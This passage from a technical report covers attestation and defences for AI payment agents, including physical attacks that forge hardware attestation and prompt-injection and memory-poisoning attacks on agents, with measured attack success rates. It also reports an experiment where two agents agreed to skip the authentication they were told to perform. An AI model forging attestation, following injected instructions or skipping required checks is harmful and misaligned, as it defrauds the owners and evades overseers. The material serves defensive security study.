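and sends n<sub>2</sub> to the matching agent, whose hardware includes it in a signed report. The ledger can calculate n<sub>2</sub> itself. If the value matches, the matching agent's hardware produced its report after the ledger made this request, and in response to this invoice agent. The cost is a new attestation at every step for every payment. At about 1.2 seconds each, the time that EnclaveX needed for a full check, a chain of three machines would take under four seconds, which is fine for payments, though even fresh reports would miss a break-in since start-up.

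#### When both sides need evidence

*MAGE* (2020) points out that ordinary attestation works in one direction. But the invoice agent needs to verify that the matching agent runs approved software before it sends an invoice, and the matching agent needs to verify the same about the invoice agent before it reveals the company's orders. Mutual checks are difficult because each agent needs a reference value for the other. If each agent's program contains the other's hash, the company can't finish either program first, because completing one changes the hash that the other needs.

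*MAGE* solves this for Intel's SGX by giving each program enough shared data to calculate the others' hashes when it runs, so no third party has to vouch for them. It would be easier for the company to put its own public key in both programs and sign a separate list of approved hashes, with a version number so that nobody can bring back an old list. This makes the company a trusted third party, which is acceptable when it owns both agents.

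If the matching agent belongs to the supplier and runs on a different make of chip, each side also needs the other chip maker's certificates and checking code. Both organisations must agree on who may approve new software, and both reports must be tied to the same connection, or an attacker could relay one of them. Even after a successful exchange, each side still depends on the other's hardware. If somebody can forge Intel's reports, a genuine AMD machine will accept the forgery even though its own report is valid.

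Thijsman and colleagues suggest a different arrangement for organisations that don't trust each other. Both put their programs into one confidential VM, where a sandbox keeps each program from reading the other's data. A fixed document lists the participants, the programs, the data they may exchange and the results that may leave the VM. The VM's attestation report covers this document, so each side checks a single report. In tests, the slowdown ranged from negligible to about twofold, depending on how a program used memory. Both organisations have to trust the same chip maker and the same sandbox, and the agent's supplier would have to let the agent run on a machine the supplier doesn't control.

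## Physical attacks and proof of who runs the machine

Attestation works only while the key that signs the reports stays secret. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that anyone who can physically open a server can steal such keys, or read and alter protected memory, with equipment that costs less than many laptops. A report signed with a stolen key passes all the usual checks because the key came from a genuine chip.

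### Same data, same ciphertext

A confidential VM's data leaves the processor whenever the processor stores it in the server's memory modules. The processor encrypts it first, and the result depends on only three things:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The memory encryption key doesn't change while the VM runs, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the connection between processor and memory can't decrypt the data directly, but if they already know some of it, they can recognise it when its ciphertext reappears. By matching enough ciphertexts while a program uses a secret key, they can work out that key. *TEE Anchor* calls this determinism a major root cause of the recent attacks.

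Longer encryption keys don't help against an attacker who can watch the memory, because that attacker can read a VM's memory without breaking the cipher or AMD's key management. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer, notes that AMD has moved from 128-bit to 256-bit encryption, and says that an attacker has to break one or the other. That is right for an attacker who controls only the host's software.

Intel's older protection for desktop chips resisted this kind of attack by varying an extra input on every write, so that repeated data looked different each time. But it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel dropped this design on servers in order to protect up to 1 TB.

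### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

All three attacks of 2025 put an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and the memory. WireTap and TEE.fail only read the traffic, while Battering RAM changes it so that the processor allows access to memory it should protect.

| Attack | Hardware | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, in under 45 minutes |
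| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, in about 15 minutes, and a program's signing keys from an AMD VM |

According to Chuang and colleagues, earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace and requires only limited access to the motherboard, which a data centre's maintenance staff, for example, could have. The electronic test equipment maker Keysight (2025) points out that WireTap and Battering RAM don't depend on software bugs.

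A stolen Intel attestation key is more useful to an attacker than the contents of one VM. Suppose the company moves the invoice agent to a cheap hosting provider whose owner has taken the key from one of its servers.

1. The company's key server sends a nonce.
2. The owner starts the agent program on an ordinary machine with no protection.
3. The owner writes a report that contains the nonce, the approved measurement and a public key of their own, and signs it with the stolen key.
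4. The verifier finds a valid signature, certificates that lead to Intel, and the expected measurement.
5. The key server releases the key to the agent's memory. The owner can now read every supplier record, and can alter the program so that it pays someone else.

Researchers have done much the same on real systems. The WireTap team used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a privacy-focused blockchain, and received a secret that the network's machines share, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The TEE.fail team forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification gave it the top rating, "UpToDate". Updating the server beforehand would not have prevented this, since Chuang and colleagues took their keys from fully updated machines.

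The hosted model in cloud B is exposed too. Nvidia's GPU protection relies on the confidential VM the GPU is attached to, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Chuang and colleagues forged the VM's report and presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They then ran a language-model application with no protection, and it passed attestation. An operator who did the same could read the company's invoices even though the company had checked both chips.

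#### Stealing AMD's keys without opening the server

TEE.fail didn't capture AMD's attestation keys, which AMD keeps in a separate security processor. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026), Shen and Qin used only software to extract the permanent secret from which each Milan chip derives its attestation keys. Milan is the first generation of AMD server chips with SEV-SNP.

AMD designed these keys so that a break-in to old firmware wouldn't endanger newer firmware. Leaving out some layers, the chip starts from its secret seed and hashes it repeatedly:

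s<sub>255</sub> = seed, s<sub>i−1</sub> = H(s<sub>i</sub>)

Firmware version 7 receives s<sub>7</sub>, from which it can compute s<sub>6</sub> but not s<sub>8</sub>, because the hash is one-way. An attacker with the seed can compute the value for every version, including those AMD hasn't released. AMD therefore can't fix an affected chip by releasing firmware with a higher version number.

The attacker needs full control of the host's software and firmware, which a cloud operator has. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so the company could refuse reports from that generation.

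### The chip makers' replies

In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy, and no protection against altered or replayed data, when the attacker has physical access. It considers the attacks out of scope and didn't plan to issue a CVE, the usual public identifier for a security flaw. It recommends an integrity mode, available on its two latest server generations at the time, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode wouldn't solve the problem, because Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists both generations as affected by the TEE.fail attack. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update.

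AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about the type of attack that includes Battering RAM. Nvidia probably can't solve the problem for its GPUs on its own, because the weakness is in the processor next to them.

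Intel and AMD had both published these limits before the attacks, so neither broke a promise. But the people customers want protection from often have physical access to the machines. New hardware has not yet fixed the problem. *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for robust fixes unrealistic as of 2026, and the DDRop attack on TDX followed in September.

### A genuine chip in the wrong building

Intel also tells relying parties in its reply to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected. An ordinary attestation report doesn't help with that, because it describes the chip and the software but not the building that houses them.

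The Ritual engineer, for example, could run Google's published firmware on a TDX machine in a basement, and the report would look the same as one from Google's data centre. In the first half of 2026, Google did not sign any evidence tying an ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machine to its premises, though it was reportedly working on this. Azure's virtual TPM and AWS's Nitro both produce evidence signed by the provider.

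Large data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, so an attacker can't easily walk in and attach a device to a server. A small hosting company may have far less security, and some networks accept machines from anonymous operators. WireTap advised networks to stop trusting arbitrary newcomers. Every network that published a response to the attacks either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them.

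### Five ways to prove who manages a machine

Platform affiliation means proof of which organisation manages the machine that produced a report. A signed statement from the organisation can prove this only if it is tied to that particular machine. Otherwise, an attacker could copy a public certificate from Google and send it with a report from a machine they run themselves.

**Provider-specific keys (VLEK)** are AMD's method. A cloud provider registered with AMD requests a key for one of its machines, identified by chip number and firmware version. The machine signs its reports with this key instead of its own, and AMD's certificate names the provider. The company checks that certificate instead of the usual one, which adds no extra step. But AMD intends the scheme for cloud providers, and it covers only SEV-SNP. Shen and Qin also say that a VLEK is no more secure than the chip key that protects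 its delivery. If an intruder stole a VLEK from a provider's Milan server, a customer couldn't easily reject only that server, because the reports don't identify the machine.

**Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)** are Intel's format for signed statements that a machine belongs to a named owner. Any organisation can issue one. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out the format in a draft, and Intel has released tools for it. The issuer reads the machine's identity number from Intel's certificate or a report and includes it in the statement. The verifier checks the signature and compares the number with the one in the attestation evidence. The scheme covers only SGX and TDX, and the company must decide separately which issuers to trust. The issuer need not be the owner, so a company that wants them to match must check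 that too.

The draft has no way to revoke an individual endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. If a provider sold a server two years into that period, the buyer could show an endorsement in the provider's name for three more years. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter validity periods and a factory reset on sale, which gives the machine a new number. But a thief who copied the old key before the reset could presumably keep using it with the old number and endorsement until the endorsement expired or someone revoked a certificate it depends on.

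**TEE Anchor**, from September 2026, uses the same idea on more hardware: SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA. For the hosting provider, it would work like this:

1. The provider reads the chip's number from a report or certificate that the chip maker has signed.
2. It puts the number in a certificate, signs that with its own authority's key and publishes it.
3. When the agent's VM presents a report, the company first carries out the normal attestation checks.
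4. It then checks the provider's certificate and compares the two chip numbers. It can also check a list of certificates that the provider has revoked.

A report forged with a key stolen from the basement chip fails at the fourth step, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that chip, whose number the provider never certified. The provider can also revoke its own certificates without waiting for Intel or AMD.

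The comparison added about 5.2 milliseconds (36%) to verification on TDX and 5.5 milliseconds (4.5%) on SGX. The percentage was smaller on SGX because the normal check there already included a call to Microsoft's verifier. Registering a machine took 6 to 7 milliseconds. The Arm test ran on an emulator because no production hardware was available. *TEE Anchor* wouldn't work where a provider's SEV-SNP reports hide the chip number, as they do on AWS's shared servers.

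**Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA)**, from the paper *Proof of Cloud*, adds evidence from a TPM certified by the cloud provider. On a normal cloud VM, Intel's registers and the provider's virtual TPM both record how the VM started, and the verifier checks that the two records agree. On a rented physical server, the customer or an intruder may control the host's software, so DCEA uses a physical TPM. Intel's start-up protection records measurements of the host software in that TPM, which releases the virtual TPM's signing key only if the software is as expected. The VM then includes a hash of the matching public key in its attestation report.

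The prototype ran on TDX machines at Google. SEV-SNP lacks the registers DCEA needs for software that loads after launch, and Azure's paravisor measures different components from those in the VM's own record, so the two sets of measurements can't be matched. *TEE Anchor* cites DCEA's own timings of about 300 milliseconds for evidence from a virtual TPM and 550 for evidence from a physical one. An attacker can also target the physical TPM by placing a device between it and the processor. The Trusted Computing Group's draft *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) addresses this attack.

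DCEA's formal proof assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature, but TEE.fail makes that forgery possible. An attacker with a stolen Intel key might rent a genuine machine at Google, copy its measurements into a forged report, and send that report with the genuine machine's evidence. The company should therefore check the chip number too.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the paper, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Its members inspect each machine in person, and a majority must vote to add it. The register is useful when the operator can't or won't sign anything, but someone has to visit every chip. The Ritual engineer found that only this human inspection was operating, while continuous monitoring and cryptographic checks based on DCEA were still planned.

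| Scheme | Hardware | Whom the company must also trust | Extra work per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | SEV-SNP | The cloud provider | None |
| POE | SGX, TDX | The issuer of the endorsement | One signature and one comparison |
| TEE Anchor | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, CCA | The organisation that manages the machine | About 5 ms on TDX |
| DCEA | TDX so far | The cloud provider and its TPMs | About 300 or 550 ms |
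| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Chips that members have inspected | The members | A lookup, after an inspection in person |

Even a half-second delay is acceptable for a payment, so the company should choose by coverage and trust rather than speed. *TEE Anchor* seems the best fit for an agent that runs on both AMD and Intel machines, if both clouds agree to issue certificates. Until they do, the company has to use whatever each provider already signs.

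### Trusting the operator again

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes the purpose of a TEE as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Proof of affiliation partly undoes that separation, because it is useful only if the named organisation is honest and guards its servers well. A reader of the Ritual engineer's essay asked whether its conclusion was "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?" The engineer replied that attestation fails when an attacker has the physical machine, and that a large provider's custody of the machine addresses this weakness.

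That is a fair answer, since a TEE still means the company doesn't have to trust every administrator who has remote access. However, this holds only if remote attacks fail. On a Milan server, an administrator could use Shen and Qin's method remotely, so guards at the door wouldn't prevent it.

The certificate also doesn't show how well the organisation protects its building. *TEE Anchor* assumes that attackers can't reach the organisation's own machines, and leaves physical security to the organisation. *Proof of Cloud* argues that a provider would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. This is plausible for Google but less so for a small hosting provider. A fraudster can also set up a business and truthfully certify that it manages its own servers. The company's own data centre has the same weakness, since an employee may be able to reach the ledger's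 server more easily than one at Google.

Reputation also offers less protection when customers never find out. In the United States, the government can demand records with a national security letter, which usually forbids the recipient to mention it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* counts more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. It suggests that a compelled provider could capture data as it enters or leaves a protected VM, and speculates that a chip maker might have to hand over keys. It also quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who thinks confidential computing should aim to make forced disclosure too expensive, rather than to remove the host from the set of trusted parties.

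The company could rely less on any one operator by using two. Suppose one machine in cloud A and another in the company's data centre both check each payment, and the ledger pays only if they agree. If each operator has a 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of the other, there is a 0.01% chance that both are corrupt, so a false payment becomes much less likely. But if both machines hold the supplier records, either operator can leak them, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1.99%, up from 1% with a single operator. The second machine should therefore hold only what it needs to check the account number.

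## Systems that join identity, memory and attestation

The ledger could ask the invoice agent for a certificate, a hardware report and a proof about its memory, and check each one separately. A thief could still pass all the checks. Suppose the thief has copied the agent's certificate key from an old disk image and sends a $40,000 payment request from a laptop:

- The laptop uses the copied key to prove that it is the "invoice agent".
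- The thief forwards the ledger's nonce to the genuine agent's VM in cloud A, and passes the VM's valid report back to the ledger.
- The thief supplies an old copy of the supplier's record, with a proof that leads to a root the agent really signed on May 12.

The certificate describes a laptop, the report describes a VM in cloud A, and the memory proof describes a database as it was before staff corrected it, even though all three are genuine. In May 2026, Forough and colleagues found no widely established framework that combined the hardware tools into a complete system for agents.

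### One key for all the evidence

The company can prevent this by making everything depend on one key that exists only inside the attested agent.

1. When the VM starts, the agent program generates a key pair and, as before, gets a signed hardware report that covers the public key and a nonce. This time the nonce comes from the company's certificate issuer, and the approved program has no function that exports the private key.
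2. The issuer checks the report and then signs a one-hour certificate linking this public key to the name "invoice agent". It refuses any key that comes without a report.
3. The agent loads its memory and checks it against the latest root, say version 42.
4. For each payment, the ledger sends a nonce of its own, and the agent signs the payment details together with that nonce and the memory version:

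request signature = Sign(private key, H(payment, ledger's nonce, memory root, version))

The thief's laptop now fails verification because the issuer never certified the copied key, the genuine VM's report covers a different public key, and the old root doesn't match the one the ledger keeps for version 42. The processor hasn't measured the memory itself, so the ledger relies on the agent program to supply the correct root, which is reasonable because the report shows which program holds the key.

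*PRA-TLS* (2026) defends against a similar relay attack, in which a malicious program presents another machine's evidence as its own. The verifier accepts evidence only if two protected programs have already derived the same secret key. An analysis with the protocol-checking tool Tamarin confirmed that an attacker in its model can't learn that key.

If the agent passes attestation at 9:00 and an intruder breaks into the VM at 9:30, the intruder can still use the key until the certificate expires at 10:00. The ledger may also refuse legitimate requests when several sessions share one memory. Every note the agent stores changes the root, so a request's memory version may be out of date by the time it reaches the ledger. The company could avoid most of these refusals by keeping suppliers' bank accounts in a separate tree, since those accounts rarely change.

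Ordinary code has to run these checks, because a language model might agree to skip them. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents had instructions to authenticate each other. In one run, they agreed that only one of them would authenticate the other.

### Omega: many agents in one protected machine

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (December 2025) describes a platform called Omega that includes much of this. It runs many agents inside a single confidential VM on an AMD processor and uses an Nvidia H100 for the language model. Giving each agent its own confidential VM would limit the damage from a flaw in the shared software, but such a VM took about 18 seconds to start, and an AMD server can run only about 500.

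Omega's design uses AMD's privilege levels inside a VM to separate the agents. A small monitor runs at the highest level and records what software loads. The software that manages the agents runs at the next level, and the agents and the language model run at the lowest.

Omega treats all components that outsiders supply as untrusted until it has measured them, including the agents' code, the model, the prompts and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a model). It then trusts each component to behave as its measurement implies, an assumption that may not hold for a language model.

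Measuring everything for every request would be slow, so Omega uses "differential attestation", which measures only what is new:

1. The user sends a nonce and receives a hardware report on the platform. The report covers the nonce, a hash of the GPU's own report and a hash of a fresh public key, which the user needs to set up an encrypted channel.
2. The first time an agent runs, Omega measures its code, model, adapters and policy, and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
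3. For each request, Omega measures only the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the saved hashes and a new nonce in a short report.

Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6, the agent 1.6, and the input and output about 0.2. A user would therefore wait about 26 seconds for a complete first check and about 0.2 seconds for each later one.

The resulting attested identity is a set of hashes showing which code, model, adapters and policy produced a particular answer, so it changes if someone swaps an adapter. It doesn't include an owner, so the company would still need certificates. Omega also keeps the agents' long-term memory in an encrypted log with a counter, which reveals rollbacks. However, the report on each request doesn't include the state of that memory, so the payment ledger would still need the agent to include a root and version number.

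#### Measured speed and policy tests

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* reports that Omega was slower than unprotected systems on a set of web tasks, although the paper describes its performance as matching theirs. Each step took 7% longer on average than with agents in ordinary VMs and 36% longer than with agents in containers. Omega was 5% to 20% faster than giving each agent its own confidential VM. These figures leave out the time for taking measurements. Omega's clearest advantages were in starting a new agent, which took about 0.1 seconds, and in memory use, which was about a tenth of that of separate confidential VMs.

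The bigger problem is that the prototype had neither isolation by privilege level nor measured start-up. The researchers timed a switch between levels separately and estimated that isolation would add at most 0.03% to the running time. The estimate seems plausible, but it doesn't show whether the isolation would hold against an attack.

Omega also supports policies that restrict which servers and tools an agent uses, with what arguments and how many times. Software outside the agent enforces them. The researchers tested five types of attack, using an adapted public benchmark and malicious prompts they wrote themselves, and chose a policy to match each attack. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without the policies and never with them, although in one case this depended on the user refusing to confirm a changed payment.

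Blocking an attack didn't always let the model complete the user's task. The most capable of the three models made the correct tool call 99% of the time in normal use, 71% with a malicious prompt in its input, and 81% with both the malicious prompt and the policies switched on. For the invoice agent, a policy that allowed one payment per invoice through the ledger would prevent a duplicate, but it would prevent a payment to the wrong account only if the policy also specified the right one.

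### Agent Trust Infrastructure: checks between organisations

Omega's agents share one platform, but the packaging supplier's agent runs on the supplier's systems. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, from November 2026, gives each organisation its own certificate authority. Partners exchange the authorities' public keys, and each authority can vouch only for its own organisation's agents.

The agent's identity token can also list its approved model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt. If it does, each request must carry a signed report of what the agent is currently running, which the recipient compares with the token. The recipient can therefore detect an edited prompt even though the agent's name, key and certificate haven't changed. But the agent's own host writes the report, so an attacker who controls the host can report the approved prompt while running another. The prototype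 has no hardware evidence that would reveal the substitution.

The researchers defined 14 attacks and simulated eight organisations, two of which took part in the security tests. They used five older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and ran most attacks 75 times, with different wordings. The table shows how often the system stopped some of the attacks.

| Attack | No defence | All checks |
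|---|---|---|
| An outsider with no credentials asks for a private record | 20% | 100% |
| Someone substitutes another model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone edits the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Someone resubmits a completed transaction | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Data contains hidden instructions | 51% | 52% |
| Someone combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

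The average rose from 43% to 84% across all 14 attacks, and from 40% to 80% across the 11 measured at every stage. Normal tasks succeeded about equally often with and without the checks (92% and 91%), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

The 84% depends heavily on which attacks the researchers chose. Eight of the 14 reached 100%, mostly because a piece of code checks specifically for that problem, and the other six averaged 63%. A list with more prompt injections would have produced a lower figure. The "no defence" column reflects how well the models resisted attacks on their own, which varied widely. One model stopped 93% of the prompt injections and two stopped none. Four of the five language models that judged the results were also among those tested. None of the 14 attacks plants a false memory that the agent uses in a later session.

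### AEGIS: checking behaviour against a job

A hijacked agent can have the approved model, tools and prompt and still do something its owner never wanted. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with AEGIS, a system that attests what an agent does. AEGIS is designed for scientists' shared computing clusters.

Before a job starts, AEGIS gets a signed profile of permitted behaviour, covering the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use and how much data it may send. The profile applies to one job number, so an attacker can't substitute a looser profile. A program on each machine records the agent's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a connection. Every second, the program sends a signed summary of these requests to a central verifier, which can slow, suspend or end the job.

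Li and colleagues implemented four attacks themselves. In three, they planted instructions in shared research files, in a temporary folder on a shared machine and in a compromised tool. In the fourth, they had two agents cooperate to leak data. AEGIS detected the attack in all three trials of each. A network filter, a file-access monitor and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four attacks, and software that analysed agents one at a time caught none.

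In a controlled test of AEGIS, removing any one of four specialised checks let exactly one attack through. The only check that caught the compromised tool searches for known injection phrases, which an attacker could reword. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions, but with so few actions the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%.

Detection took about half a second, because the researchers launched each attack halfway through the one-second reporting period. By then the agent had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, which is enough to leak a 32-byte private key, though only a small part of a research dataset. A payment could also have gone through in that time, so the company's ledger would have to hold each payment until the next summary arrived.

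AEGIS would detect the invoice agent sending the supplier list to an unknown address. It would probably miss the fraud of May 12, because the agent read its usual database, called its usual model and wrote to the usual ledger. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the profile limits the protection, and that AEGIS relies on the operating system's kernel being trustworthy. On a machine that cloud A's operator controls, trusting the kernel would require hardware evidence.

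### Shared memory and tool connections

Two agents running in separate confidential VMs on the same machine normally exchange data through memory that the hypervisor can read, so they have to encrypt everything. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) changes the firmware of Arm's CCA so that VMs that have attested each other can share a protected region of memory. On prototypes, this cut the processor cycles for communication by a factor of up to 209. Sharing one copy of a language model reduced the system's memory use by 17% to 44%. The paper reports that the firmware grew by 4% in one place and by 6% in another.

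This could help if the invoice agent and the matching agent ran on one Arm server, but not for traffic between cloud A and cloud B. A shared region makes reading faster but doesn't make the contents true, so if somebody has misled the matching agent, the invoice agent still reads a false report.

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, an extension of the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. An authority, such as the maker of the agent software, signs a certificate that lists what a tool server may do. Each message carries a keyed hash, a timestamp and a nonce, and the user must approve any flow of data from one server to another. Despite its name, AttestMCP involves no hardware evidence.

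In Maloyan and Namiot's 847 attack scenarios, AttestMCP reduced the success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. Its checks typically added 8.3 milliseconds to a message, or 2.4 once the software had stored the certificate. Maloyan and Namiot assume that users review each approval carefully. They report that 8.7% of attacks that spread between servers succeeded with AttestMCP. In an earlier comparison, they got the same figure by blocking all data flow between servers, which reduced completed tasks from 94% to 62%. Asking the user for approval, AttestMCP's default, kept completion at 87% but let 32% of the attacks through. A company that uses the default will probably see more than 12.4% of attacks succeed.

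A server's certificate also shouldn't give a host access to every tool the server offers. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), another proposed extension, forbids hosts from treating a server's admission as permission to use all its tools.

### One payment through a combined design

Suppose the company had joined all these mechanisms before May 12. Cloud B also supplies evidence about its model, as few providers do. The agent's memory still contains the note from April 7, "Packaging supplier: new account ending 4471". The supplier's genuine invoice for $40,000 arrives, and the payment goes through these steps:

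| Step | Check | An attack it stops | An attack that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's VM starts | The hardware report matches the approved software, and cloud A has certified the chip | Cloud A's operator alters the agent program | An intruder breaks in after start-up |
| The issuer certifies the agent's key | The report covers this key and a fresh nonce | A thief relays another machine's report | An employee adds a malicious program to the approved list |
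| The agent fetches the invoice | The email tool has a valid certificate and authenticates its messages | A fake tool server supplies an invented invoice | A genuine email contains hidden instructions |
| The agent loads its memory | The root and version match the ledger's copy | An administrator edits a record or restores an old one | The agent loads a false note that it stored itself |
| The model proposes a payment | CPU and GPU reports cover this connection and the model's hash | Cloud B substitutes a cheaper model | The genuine model believes the false note |
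| The matching agent confirms the delivery | It has an attested key and a token for this order only | An impostor confirms a delivery | A forged delivery note misleads the real matching agent |
| The agent sends the request | Its signature covers the account, amount, nonce and memory version | Someone changes the account on the way or sends the request twice | The agent signs a false account number |
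| The ledger decides | The amount is within the limit, and the manager approved the batch | A hijacked agent requests $400,000 | A hijacked agent requests $40,000 |

The fraud gets through at the memory step. Version 42 includes the false note because the agent itself stored it in April. The memory is therefore current and unaltered, and the agent that loads it is correctly identified and attested. The later checks do not cover whether the account number is correct.

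The company needs a rule about where the number came from. *ClawMMU* (2026) describes a design with such a rule, using an invoice as an example. A monitor that the model can't bypass labels the invoice when it enters, and the label stays with any summary that the agent stores. When the agent later loads the summary, the monitor checks whether its source has been revoked. It checks the labels again before a payment and blocks the payment if nobody has approved it. For account 4471, the payment would wait until a clerk approved it.

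Joining the checks makes the monitor harder to evade, because a copy of the agent without it would not get a certificate. The signature on a request is therefore evidence that the monitor was in place when the agent started. A tired clerk can still approve the false account, and the ledger will then receive a fully valid request.

The signed memory version would also help the investigation. If the company keeps old versions, the staff can open version 42, find the note that supplied the account number and follow its label back to the email of April 7. Without the version number, they would have to guess what the agent's memory contained when it made the payment.
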